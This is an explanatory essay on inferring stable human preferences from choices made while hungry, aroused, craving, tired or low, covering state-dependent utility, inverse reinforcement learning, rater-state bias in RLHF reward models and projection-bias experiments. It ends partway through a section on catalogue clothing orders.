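# Inferring stable human preferences from choices made in transient states

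## What it means to infer preferences from choices made in a passing state

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from their choices. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. Engineers use it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down directly. Both usually assume that a person's wants stay the same while the data are collected. But people choose while hungry, tired, aroused or low. These are internal states, passing conditions that affect what a person chooses, sometimes in ways that have little to do with what the person wants on other days.

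An office worker who skipped breakfast orders next week's lunches at eleven in the morning and chooses a burger and fries for all five days. A caterer who learns from past orders would conclude that she prefers burgers to salads. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on how hunger affected her choices.

### How hunger gets into the order

Hunger may have changed what is good for her. A heavy meal is worth more on an empty stomach. If she skips breakfast every day, she will be just as hungry at next week's lunches, so the burgers will suit her. The economist Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, used the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, pain and craving, and held that a rational person takes them into account. It makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain.

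Alternatively, hunger may have distorted a forecast. Suppose she will eat breakfast next week and knows that she will be less hungry then, but underestimates how much less. Economists call this error projection bias. She does like burgers when she is hungry, but she has applied that preference to a day when she will be less hungry. This is an error by the standard that Read and van Leeuwen (1998) state in *Predicting Hunger*, which is that when a decision has delayed consequences, the relevant preferences are those the person will have when the consequences arrive.

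Or she may not endorse her own order. She had resolved to eat lighter lunches and correctly predicts her appetite, but she ticks the burgers anyway, knowing that she will regret it. Such cases are the main puzzle of Loewenstein's paper, which asks why people knowingly act against their own interest. This explanation is less natural for food a week away than for food that arrives at once, because Loewenstein thought that hunger makes people short-sighted mainly in trade-offs between now and later. If the same form included today's lunch, the explanation would be a strong candidate for that choice.

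The form looks the same in every case, but depending on the case, the caterer should send the burgers, something smaller, or the salad she had resolved to have. Sorting internal states into those that distort choices and those that don't wouldn't help, because the same state can be a good reason for a choice when it is mild and override judgment when it is strong. In Loewenstein's account of sleepiness, someone slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. Someone sleepier stays in bed too long and learns to put the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

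A choice can fail to reflect a preference only if the two are different things. The problem of passing states therefore needs a psychological reading, on which a preference is something in the mind that ranks options, or another reading of this kind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed instead to define preferences in terms of choice and to drop any reference to mental states. On that definition, the order is her preference, and it makes no sense to ask whether hunger distorted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and the psychological reading now appears to dominate.

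### Two readings of "stable preference"

A stable preference is what persists across a person's internal states, and there are two quite different things that might persist.

On one reading, a stable preference is a single ranking that holds in every internal state. The office worker, for example, prefers salads on Mondays and Fridays, hungry or full, and hunger only interferes with how she expresses that preference. Loewenstein's 1996 paper leans toward this reading. He described tastes as information stored in memory about how desirable different things are. He contrasted them with visceral factors, which change faster, vary with outside circumstances such as deprivation, and leave no permanent change in a person's dispositions.

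The other candidate is a fixed rule for how the ranking varies. The Alignment Forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of a person who might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or might want oranges only after a week of apples. The person's ranking of fruit changes according to a rule that stays the same. Economists have long favoured this approach. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) defends the assumption of stable tastes and attributes changes in behaviour to other factors, such as the skills and experience a person has built up.

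The two readings call for different methods. If there is one ranking, and the choices she makes when hungry disagree with those she makes when full, at least one set contains an error. The analyst's job is to remove it, by correcting for hunger or by asking her when she is calm and fed. If there is a rule, the disagreement is evidence of how her preferences vary with hunger. The analyst must then record hunger, collect choices at several levels of it, and estimate a value for each level instead of averaging across them, which would hide the variation.

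Under the fixed-rule reading, any change in behaviour can be made to fit a stable rule if the analyst may add another condition to the rule, even one that nobody can observe. The reading is therefore testable only when the conditions are few and measurable.

### State-dependent utility

The usual notation for such a rule comes from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They write a person's utility at a moment as u(c,s), where c is what she consumes or undergoes and s is the condition that shapes her tastes. Economists call this state-dependent utility. They interpret both variables broadly, so c can be a meal, a noise or a medical condition, and s can reflect past behaviour, as in addiction, or outside influences on mood.

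Schilbach (2020) gives a numerical example in *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias*, a lecture for an MIT course. A burger adds as much to a person's utility as $5 when she is hungry and $1 when she is full, so those are the most she will pay for it in each state. Her choices are consistent because the same utility function, u(c,s), applies in both states, but no single dollar value for the burger fits both.

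### From rewards to behaviour and back

Most real choices come in sequences, where an action now changes the options later. The standard model of such sequences is the Markov decision process. At each step the person is in an environment state x, the outside situation in which she acts, and picks an action a. She receives a reward r(x,a), and the environment moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′|x,a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For the lunch order, x might include the day, the menu and the balance on her meal account, but it includes her hunger only if the modeler adds it.

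The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + β Σ p(x′|x,a) V(x′)

The sum runs over the possible next environment states, and V(x′) is the value of acting well from x′ onwards. Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

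A difficulty comes up at once. A perfect optimiser always takes the action with the highest Q, so a person who orders a burger on one Monday and a salad on an identical Monday fits no reward at all, short of an exact tie. The usual repair is the softmax choice rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

probability of a in x = exp(Q(x,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(x,a′)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, and σ sets how random the choice is. The best action becomes certain as σ shrinks towards zero, and all actions become equally likely as σ grows.

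Economists had earlier developed a similar approach, using dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with inverse reinforcement learning. Both approaches use Markov decision processes and search for the reward whose implied behaviour best fits the observations. Their most common versions also use the same softmax formula to predict choices and the same equation for V.

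Economics and machine learning explain the randomness differently. In the economic version, which John Rust developed in 1987 from Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices, each action carries an extra reward ε(a), called a taste shock, that the person sees and the observer does not. The person always takes the best action, shock included, but looks random to the observer. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the observer's probabilities are exactly the softmax. In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula in 2010 by choosing the most random of all the ways of behaving that match the demonstrator's average record. An earlier method, Bayesian IRL, treats departures from the best action as mistakes.

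The choice of derivation matters for the office worker because her burger order was the best choice for her at that moment if it was a taste shock, but the worse choice if it was a mistake. The softmax formula fits her orders equally well either way, so a good fit is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Preference inference is most widely used today to train chatbots, where people compare answers instead of demonstrating behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Raters then mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and these labels train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developers train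 the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

To turn labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the softmax rule for two options. In the notation of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

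If answer a has a score of 2 and answer b a score of 1, raters should prefer a about 73% of the time. Training works in reverse, so if 73% of labels favour a, the model learns to score a about one point above b. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit equally well, because only the gap matters.

The formula assumes what Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a stable target, meaning that each pair has one true probability of a being preferred and every label is a noisy draw from it. Datasets typically include the prompt, the two answers and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier. They hardly ever include the rater state, which is the person's internal state while labelling.

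### Identification

A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A million forms, all filled in by the worker while hungry and for the following week, would help the caterer no more than one form in deciding between the competing explanations of her order. Different data would help, such as forms she filled in after lunch or a record of what she leaves on the plate.

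Rewards are hard to identify even without internal states. Rawat and Rust explain that choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the Q values of actions in the same environment state. With ten environment states and three actions, there are thirty unknown rewards, but the observed behaviour supplies only twenty independent numbers because the three probabilities in each environment state must add up to one.

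The gap has a definite shape. Take any function h that assigns a number to each environment state, and replace the reward by

r(x,a) + β Σ p(x′|x,a) h(x′) − h(x)

The change takes back on arrival in the next environment state whatever it added on leaving the last one, so it gives no action an advantage over another and behaviour stays the same. Infinitely many rewards therefore fit the same data perfectly. But two rewards that predict the same orders in this canteen can predict different orders in a canteen with different transition probabilities.

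Analysts close the gap with assumptions. A common one fixes the reward of one action in each environment state, for instance by setting the reward of "order nothing" to zero. Rawat and Rust call this far from innocuous, because if the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly but the estimated rewards are false. Analysts can also observe the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, which identifies the reward up to a constant. Both approaches assume that she chooses well by her own standards, and an impossibility theorem for IRL shows that the identification problem is much worse without that assumption.

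### Where an unrecorded internal state ends up

None of the basic models has a variable for unrecorded hunger, so its effect on the data can only appear in the noise or the estimated reward.

Schilbach's burger buyer shows how hunger can be mistaken for either noise or part of the reward. Suppose her choices involve no randomness: she buys below $5 when hungry and below $1 when full. An analyst records only prices and purchases. If she is hungry on half her visits, regardless of price, she buys about half the time at every price between $1 and $5. A softmax model with one value for the burger cannot reproduce that plateau. Fitting it to prices spread evenly from zero to $6 gives a value of $3, which is wrong on every visit, and a large σ, which treats the effect of hunger as noise. If all the records instead come from half past twelve, when she is always hungry, the data show a sharp cutoff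 at $5 and the fit looks excellent, but the estimated reward includes the effect of hunger.

An internal state does less harm if the model absorbs it into the noise term, but the noise term absorbs it fully only under strict conditions. The standard economic model assumes that taste shocks are independent from one period to the next, given the state of the environment, but hunger builds over hours and a low mood can last for weeks. Rawat and Rust note that methods exist for persistent shocks, but that they require heavy computation. Hunger also varies with the time of day, so a model that records the time will attribute hunger's effect to it and infer that a person values burgers more at noon. That inference predicts her choices well enough until she starts eating breakfast.

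In reward models, too, the effects of a rater's state can appear as noise or as a shift in the learned preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk replace the single score with one that depends on the rater's state, then average the resulting probabilities over the states in the dataset. Suppose that rested raters place a long, careful answer two points above a short one, and so prefer it 88% of the time, while tired raters place it one point below and prefer it 27% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each group, the long answer wins 57.5% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 points. This matches neither group's gap nor the average of the two, which is 0.5. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's argument also implies that more labels help if the effects of rater states are independent and centred on a stable preference, because the effects then behave like extra noise and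 fade as the dataset grows. If some states are common and push in one direction, the shift remains however many labels are collected.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result about hidden context, their term for anything that influences a label but isn't available to the model. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and random error, and an internal state also fits the definition. A reward model trained without the context ranks options by how often each beats the others on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. In their setting, a rater in a given context always picks the option she values more, so the count depends on how often an option wins but not on how strongly it is preferred. A slight preference that is common among tired raters can therefore outrank a strong preference that fewer raters hold when rested.

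The obvious remedy is to include the internal state in the model. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object that standard IRL merges several goals into one reward, such as those of a mouse that alternates between looking for water and heading home. They add a hidden variable z to the Markov decision process, with a separate reward for each value of z. This makes the rewards harder to identify. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that once rewards may vary over time, the ambiguity present with a fixed reward can arise again at every step, so the analyst needs further assumptions, such as that the reward switches rarely.

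*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) indexes the reward by a person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two such rewards can assign different values to the same event, just as the hungry worker and the full one value Tuesday's burger differently. Adding the cognitive state to the model records that difference accurately, but no estimate can settle whose evaluation the caterer should serve, so somebody still has to decide.

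## Projection bias: the model and the laboratory experiments

The office worker's order reflects what she will want next week only as accurately as she can predict it. Economists have a simple formula for how much a person's current internal state affects such a prediction, and experiments on hunger, arousal, craving and tiredness give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

### The formula

Loewenstein and colleagues use the utility function u(c,s) to describe a person who knows which way her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

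Let s be the internal state in which she will consume c, and s′ the internal state she is in now. Her prediction of her future utility is a weighted average of the truth and her present taste:

ũ(c,s|s′) = (1 − a)·u(c,s) + a·u(c,s′)

The weight a ranges from 0, where she predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she expects them to be the same as today's.

A burger is worth $5 to Schilbach's buyer when she is hungry and $1 when she is full. Suppose a is 0.4. If she is hungry now and ordering for a day when she will be full, she expects the burger to be worth 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $5 = $2.60. At a price of $2, she will order it and regret it. If she is full now and ordering for a day when she will be hungry, she expects it to be worth 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $1 = $3.40. At a price of $4, she will turn down a burger that would have been worth $5 to her.

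The error can therefore go in either direction, depending on her current internal state, whereas present bias favours the immediate reward in every state. A person with present bias may also foresee that she will give in to temptation, but a person who mispredicts her tastes cannot be aware of the mistake while she is making it. Loewenstein and colleagues allow that she may still know her general tendency, like a shopper who has learned not to go to the supermarket hungry.

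The formula is deliberately crude. It uses one value of a for all internal states, which implies that a person is as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a cocaine addiction. It also implies that hungry people are exactly as bad at imagining fullness as full people are at imagining hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues call the formula too restrictive to serve as a general definition. It also assumes that people predict the direction of change correctly. They name noise as a possible exception, because people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated by it.

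The model also assumes that the person correctly foresees how hungry she will be but misjudges how that hunger will change her tastes. Someone who misjudged the hunger itself could place the same order, so an observer who sees only the order can't tell which mistake was made. Loewenstein and colleagues say that assuming the second mistake instead would make little difference to their results.

### Why repeated chances to buy lead to overbuying

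Projection bias is as likely to make someone order too little for a single lunch as too much, but Loewenstein and colleagues show that it leads on average to too many purchases of durable goods such as tents.

Suppose that a good lasts D days and costs P. Its value to the buyer on a given day is μ, which varies at random from day to day around an average of μ̄. If she can't use it on the day she buys it, her mood in the shop has no bearing on what it is worth to her, which is Dμ̄ − P. But with projection bias, on a day when her valuation is μ₁, she perceives the purchase to be worth

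Dμ̄ + aD(μ₁ − μ̄) − P

The middle term represents her mistake of applying a fraction a of today's enthusiasm, or lack of it, to every day she will own the good.

A $120 tent would last 100 days and give her an average of $1 of enjoyment a day, so she should not buy it. But on one day in ten, perhaps the first warm day after rain, camping appeals to her so much that she values the tent at $2 a day. If a is 0.3, the tent seems worth $100 + 0.3 × 100 × $1 = $130 on such a day, and she buys it.

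If she visits the shop only once, the chance of this mistake is 10%. If she passes the shop on ten days, the chance of at least one day of high enthusiasm is 65%, and over thirty days it is 96%. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the tent costs $98, she should buy it, but on an ordinary day it seems to be worth only about $97 and she walks past. She can come back and buy it tomorrow, whereas she usually can't return a used tent. With unlimited chances to buy, she will eventually buy everything she should, along with some things she shouldn't.

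Loewenstein and colleagues use projection bias to explain impulse purchases, which economists had mostly attributed to present bias. Present bias explains well why people eat too many crisps, because the pleasure is immediate and the harm comes later. It is less convincing for a tent, because most of the pleasure of owning one also comes later. Projection bias would also explain why sellers create excitement and press for a quick decision, and why some laws let buyers cancel a purchase within a few days.

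The same argument implies that purchases cluster on days of unusual enthusiasm, so an analyst who treats each purchase as proof that the good was worth its price will overestimate its value. A larger dataset will not help, because the additional purchases also come from enthusiastic days. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* reports evidence of this effect in more than forty million vehicle sales, where the weather on the day of purchase affects whether people choose a convertible.

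### Snacks chosen a week ahead

*Predicting Hunger* reports the best-known test of the formula. Read and van Leeuwen offered employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. Each employee could choose fruit (apples and bananas) or a less healthy snack (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated nuts). Nobody told the employees that they were in an experiment.

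Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day to vary hunger. They asked some people immediately after lunch and others late in the afternoon. They also told each person whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon, so that people could take their future hunger into account. This produced four groups of 50. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were:

| | Hungry at delivery | Sated at delivery |
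|---|---|---|
| **Hungry when choosing** | 78% | 42% |
| **Sated when choosing** | 56% | 26% |

The rows show that people foresaw how hunger would change their tastes. Among those choosing while hungry, 78% wanted junk food for an afternoon when they would be hungry and 42% for a time when they would just have eaten. The columns show the forecasting error. Hunger at the time of choosing should not affect what someone will want a week later, yet it raised the share choosing junk food by 22 percentage points when the food would arrive at a hungry time and by 16 points when it would arrive just after they had eaten. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times.

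These four figures are enough to estimate *a* roughly. Under the softmax choice rule, the difference in value between two options is proportional to the log-odds of choosing one of them, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 1.27 for 78%, −0.32 for 42%, 0.24 for 56% and −1.05 for 26%.

If the two groups who chose in the same state in which they would eat, hungry for hungry and sated for sated, show people's true tastes, the full effect of hunger is the distance from −1.05 to 1.27, which is 2.31 when calculated from the unrounded values. Hungry people choosing for a sated moment should have been at −1.05 but were 0.72 above it. That is 31% of the full distance, so a is about 0.31. Sated people choosing for a hungry moment should have been at 1.27 but were 1.02 below it, so their a is about 0.44.

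This calculation assumes that people in the four groups have similar tastes and make equally noisy choices. It also assumes that the time of day affects choices only through hunger, although people are also more tired at five o'clock than at one. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. Finally, the calculation assumes that the matched groups' choices reveal their true tastes, which is doubtful because many people in every group switched from fruit to junk food when they unexpectedly got to choose again on the day. Using the log-odds scale matters little, because the raw percentages give almost the same answers, 0.31 and 0.42.

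Both estimates are also imprecise. With only 50 people in each group, each has a standard error of about 0.16, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The data suggest that a is well above zero and well below one, but they can't show whether hungry or sated people are worse forecasters.

Hunger is a demanding test because everybody has years of practice at predicting it. Other studies found similar effects, though none repeated the Amsterdam design. Gilbert, Gill and Wilson reported in 2002 that hungry people expected to like spaghetti for breakfast more than people who had just eaten did. Two studies of grocery shopping, from 1968 and 2002, support the folk wisdom that people buy too much on an empty stomach.

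A frequently cited 2013 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, which reported that hungry shoppers choose more high-calorie food, should no longer count as evidence. *JAMA Internal Medicine* retracted the article in 2018, after Cornell University, where Wansink worked, said that it could not vouch for the results without the original data. The conclusion may still be true, and its plausibility is probably one reason people repeated it for so long.

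### Hunger and impatience

Hunger could also affect choices by making people less willing to wait. Experiments on this usually offer a smaller reward now or a larger one later, and compare the choices of fasted people with those of people who have eaten. Jordan Skrynka and Benjamin Vincent reported in 2019 that hunger made people much less willing to wait for food, and somewhat less willing to wait for other rewards.

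The result for food is hard to interpret because a hungry person who takes one sandwich now over two next week may simply want a sandwich more now than she will then. Her choice would then be a sensible response to a change in taste, and would not show greater impatience or a mistake about the future. Money is a better test because it does not itself relieve hunger, but the evidence on money conflicts. Another fasting experiment found that hunger made people more impatient for food and less impatient for money. It would therefore be premature to model hunger as a general loss of patience.

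### Sexual arousal

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) compared men's answers to questions about sex when they were sexually aroused and when they were not. The participants were 35 male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, who answered in private on laptops by moving a marker along a scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (100). In the arousal condition, they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and could answer only when they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. The main comparison used the 24 students who answered in both conditions, on different days.

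Arousal changed many of the answers by 20 points or more. The students averaged 88 when unaroused and 69 when aroused on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know. They averaged 20 when unaroused and 45 when aroused on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no. Their factual beliefs hardly changed. For example, they gave an average of 92 in both conditions to the statement that a woman can become pregnant even if the man withdraws.

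Twelve of the students answered three times, first unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. Their third set of answers was statistically indistinguishable from their first, so having recently been highly aroused did not lead them to revise their calm answers.

Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that people have little insight into how arousal affects them. The experiment is stronger evidence that arousal changes what people say they want than that calm people forecast wrongly, because nobody observed how the students later behaved. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers given while aroused better predict how people behave in that state, but acknowledge that they cannot check this. Arousal may only have made the students more willing to admit to things. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the embarrassing questions should then have shown the largest effects, and they did not.

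Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raise another possibility, that some of the aroused students clicked carelessly because they had to handle the photographs, the arousal scale and the questions all at once. Careless clicking would move their answers towards the middle of the scale. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected arousal to raise the score, the average moved from 36 to 53, which is about what careless clicking would produce.

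To test this, Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments with 84 and 86 German students, both men and women. The students listened to erotic or neutral stories through headphones, so the task was equally difficult for everyone. They then answered questions from the original study and new ones about breaking nonsexual social norms. Careless answers would have raised scores on both kinds of question. Arousal raised only the scores on the sexual questions, by between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations depending on the group, and the effect did not differ reliably between men and women.

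Those effect sizes are probably too large. Imhoff and Schmidt left out 16 students in the first experiment and 19 in the second because their reported arousal did not match the story they had heard. These exclusions undo part of the benefit of random assignment, since the students who remain in the erotic condition are those who become aroused most readily. With everyone included, the effect was weaker but still statistically significant in the first experiment, and not significant in the second (p = 0.11). *Love on the Brain*, a further replication with 91 men and women who watched video clips, also found a smaller effect than the original. In a review, Crosby et al. (2021) mention two more studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms.

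The basic finding has held up for what people say they would do about sex, though the effect is smaller. Whether arousal also affects decisions about money is much less certain. Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that aroused students tended to be more short-sighted and to take more risks in hypothetical money choices. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people more impatient for money, and traced this to delays feeling longer. That would be a third way for an internal state to affect a choice, one that leaves the person's taste for money unchanged.

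But research on a similar kind of cue has replicated poorly. Several studies had reported that pictures of attractive people make men spend more conspicuously and take more risks. *Romance, Risk, and Replication* found strong signs of selective publication or analysis in that literature, then failed to reproduce the effects in eight studies with over 1,600 participants. These failures are a reason to wait for independent replications of Kim and Zauberman's effect before building it into a model, though they do not refute it, because the eight studies did not test impatience.

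### Opioid craving

In a 2007 study, Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of the arousal research by using real choices and by knowing which internal state the participants would be in when the consequences arrived. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, summarises the study. The participants were 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute, on a controlled schedule. Over eight weeks, they repeatedly chose between an extra dose of buprenorphine and various amounts of cash. They would receive either one five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

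Participants sometimes chose just before taking a dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just after. They valued the future dose at a median of $60 when craving and $35 when sated. Impatience can't explain the difference, since the cash and the dose would arrive on the same day. A change in what they would need can't explain it either, because the dose would be overdue in both cases. The remaining explanation is that a person who has just had a dose underestimates how much she will want one in five days.

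The formula gives a rough lower limit on the size of the error. The calculation assumes that $60 is the correct value, because the participants who gave it were craving the drug and would be craving it again. If an extra dose is worth v dollars to someone who is sated, then 35 = (1 − a) × 60 + a × v, so a = 25/(60 − v). This makes a 0.42 if the dose is worth nothing to a sated person, and higher if it is worth anything. The calculation treats group medians as if they belonged to one person, and 13 people is a very small sample, so the agreement with the estimates for snacks may be a coincidence.

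When the participants were craving and could have the extra dose at once, its median value rose to $75. The additional $15 reflects a preference for having the dose now rather than a forecast about a different internal state, which is why an experiment needs choices at several delays as well as in several states.

Loewenstein and colleagues had already described a similar result in 2003, in which people valued the future dose almost twice as much if they had not yet had their regular one. But the same six researchers produced that result, so it is not an independent replication. A survey of American high-school students provides some support of a different kind by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking five years later, and 42% were. Loewenstein and colleagues note that optimism about self-control could also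 contribute to this gap.

### Mood

There is better evidence that mood changes people's choices than that it makes them mispredict what they will want later. In 2013 Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber reported three experiments in which they made some participants sad, left others in a neutral mood, and offered everyone money now or more money later. To avoid a three-month wait, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the median neutral participant. Disgust had no such effect, so the cause was not negative feelings in general. The third experiment suggested that sadness made people more impatient only when one of the payments was immediate. These experiments show that an internal state can change the strength of present bias. However, they all come from one team, and they do not test whether sad people mispredict what they will want when they are no longer sad.

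Naturally occurring moods also correlate with changes in how people value goods. *Fluctuations in craving and mood state bias subjective valuation in addiction* had patients with opioid addiction repeatedly report how they felt over two days and say what they would pay for various goods. Patients would pay more for the goods most closely connected with their own drug use when they were more stressed, more bored, or less happy. The researchers did not induce these moods, so a bad day could have caused both the mood and the higher valuation.

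The claim that low mood distorts forecasts rests mainly on clinical descriptions. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which depressed people project their depression onto both the future and the past, so they can't imagine feeling better or remember having felt better. They suggest this may contribute to impulsive suicide. They also cite a study of 168 cancer patients receiving end-of-life care, whose will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30% within twelve hours and by more than 60% within thirty days. Fluctuations that large make forecasting errors dangerous, but the study did not test for such errors.

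### Tiredness

With hunger or arousal, a person usually makes a choice in one state and lives with it in another. With work, the state changes because of the choice itself, since people grow tired as they work and can keep changing their plans. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, applies the formula to this case. After h hours of work, a person predicts that the unpleasantness of continuing after e hours will be

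(1 − a)·D′(e) + a·D′(h)

where D′ is the true unpleasantness of working a little longer. A rested person therefore underestimates how hard the later hours will be.

In Kaufmann's example, a student called Anna is studying for an exam. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her, and the unpleasantness of carrying on equals the number of hours she has already studied, so she should stop after three hours. With a = 0.5, however, she starts the day expecting the later hours to be half as unpleasant as they will be, so she plans to study for six. After two hours, she has cut the plan to four hours in total. After three, the unpleasantness of carrying on equals the benefit, and she stops.

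Her plans are wrong all day, but she ends up doing exactly what is best for her. Kaufmann proves that this holds in general for a single task, as long as work keeps getting harder, additional work does not become more valuable, and the person can stop at any moment. If Anna had committed in the morning to working six hours, the effort would have fully cancelled out the benefit of 18.

Projection bias does not distort the time at which Anna stops studying. Researchers can therefore use that time to infer how she weighs study against tiredness, but they cannot use her timetable, her sign-ups or her promises to a study partner. Decisions made in advance and in a calm state are less trustworthy here, although researchers often treat them as more trustworthy.

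The protection disappears when the reward comes only at the end. Kaufmann considers another student, Alice, who has to finish a college application tonight. It will take six hours and involve 18 units of unpleasantness, for a benefit of 12. She should not start, but while she is rested, with a = 0.5, she expects only 9 units of unpleasantness, so she begins. As she tires, her estimate of the unpleasantness remaining rises, reaching 12 after two hours and then falling as the end approaches. She just manages to finish an application that was not worth the effort. If the benefit had been 11, she would have given up after about fifty minutes and received nothing. An observer who saw only the finished application would conclude that its benefit to her exceeded the unpleasantness.

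Projection bias also distorts how people divide their time between tasks. A person with two tasks spends too long on the first because she overestimates how much energy she will have for the second. The time she spends on each is therefore a poor measure of how much she cares about it.

### Projecting onto other people

If a person's own forecasts are unreliable, asking somebody else what she will want may not solve the problem, because that person is also in some internal state. Van Boven and Loewenstein showed the effect of such states in 2003 by asking people to read about three hikers lost overnight in the woods and say whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant. Those who had just exercised hard for at least twenty minutes were more likely to be concerned about thirst.

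Ownership has a similar effect, although it is not a bodily state. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. When rewarded for accuracy, the owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each group's guess was just over half of the way from its own average price to the other group's. In the formula, a is therefore about 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers.

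In both experiments, people may have used their own reactions as evidence just because they did not know how the others felt. Someone who has never been very thirsty has little other evidence of how it feels. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, tried to rule out this explanation by having the people making predictions do the same work themselves. Their 1,566 online participants counted how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150, a dull task that takes a little over a minute. One group, the workers, completed either 5 or 20 grids and then said how many more they would do for a bonus, under a payment rule designed to elicit honest answers. Another group, the predictors, did the same work and then guessed the workers' average answer, with a reward for accuracy.

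As expected, tired workers were less willing to continue. Predictors were accurate, on average, about workers who had done the same number of grids as they had. When the numbers differed, predictors' guesses shifted towards their own condition. In their first guesses, fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%.

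The larger figure overstates the bias, because a fresh predictor has done five grids and does not yet know how tedious twenty will be. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that this uncertainty accounts for about half of the fresh predictors' error, and projection for the rest. They also asked some fresh workers to predict how willing they themselves would be to work once tired, and these workers overestimated their willingness by about 30%. People seem to be somewhat better at predicting themselves than at predicting others, but the 30% probably includes some of the same uncertainty.

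The predictors who guessed twice about the fresh workers were accurate on average the first time, when they were fresh themselves. After completing more grids, they lowered their guesses by about 19%, and their expected earnings fell. Inexperience can't explain this change, because by then they knew more about the task and could have repeated their earlier answer.

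## Field evidence that current conditions sway lasting decisions

Most of the laboratory experiments involved snacks, hypothetical questions or a few minutes of dull work. People might forecast their tastes more carefully when spending $30,000 on a car, so economists have also looked for projection bias in sales records.

A sales record shows that someone bought a winter coat on a cold day, but not how often she expected to wear it. The purchase is sensible if she is cold and has no coat. To find an error, a study has to show that conditions on the day of the decision affect the choice more than they affect how useful the purchase will be. Signs of regret, such as returns, strengthen the case, because someone who overestimated how often she would wear a coat is more likely to send it back than someone who bought it because she needed one.

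Most of these studies use the weather, because it varies unpredictably and buyers can't control it. But the weather is only a stand-in for hunger, arousal, fatigue and low mood. It is part of the environment, and sales records don't show how it affected the buyers. They may have felt cold, cheered up or remembered that it snows in winter. Weather studies can show that people give passing conditions too much weight in lasting decisions, but the size of that error may be different for hunger.

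### Winter clothes bought by catalogue

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied about two million orders of cold-weather clothing and equipment. They found that buyers were 3.95% more likely to return an item when the temperature on the order date was 30°F lower. If buyers forecast correctly, a colder order date should leave the return rate unchanged or lower it slightly, because more cold days tend to follow and the buyer will have more use for the item.

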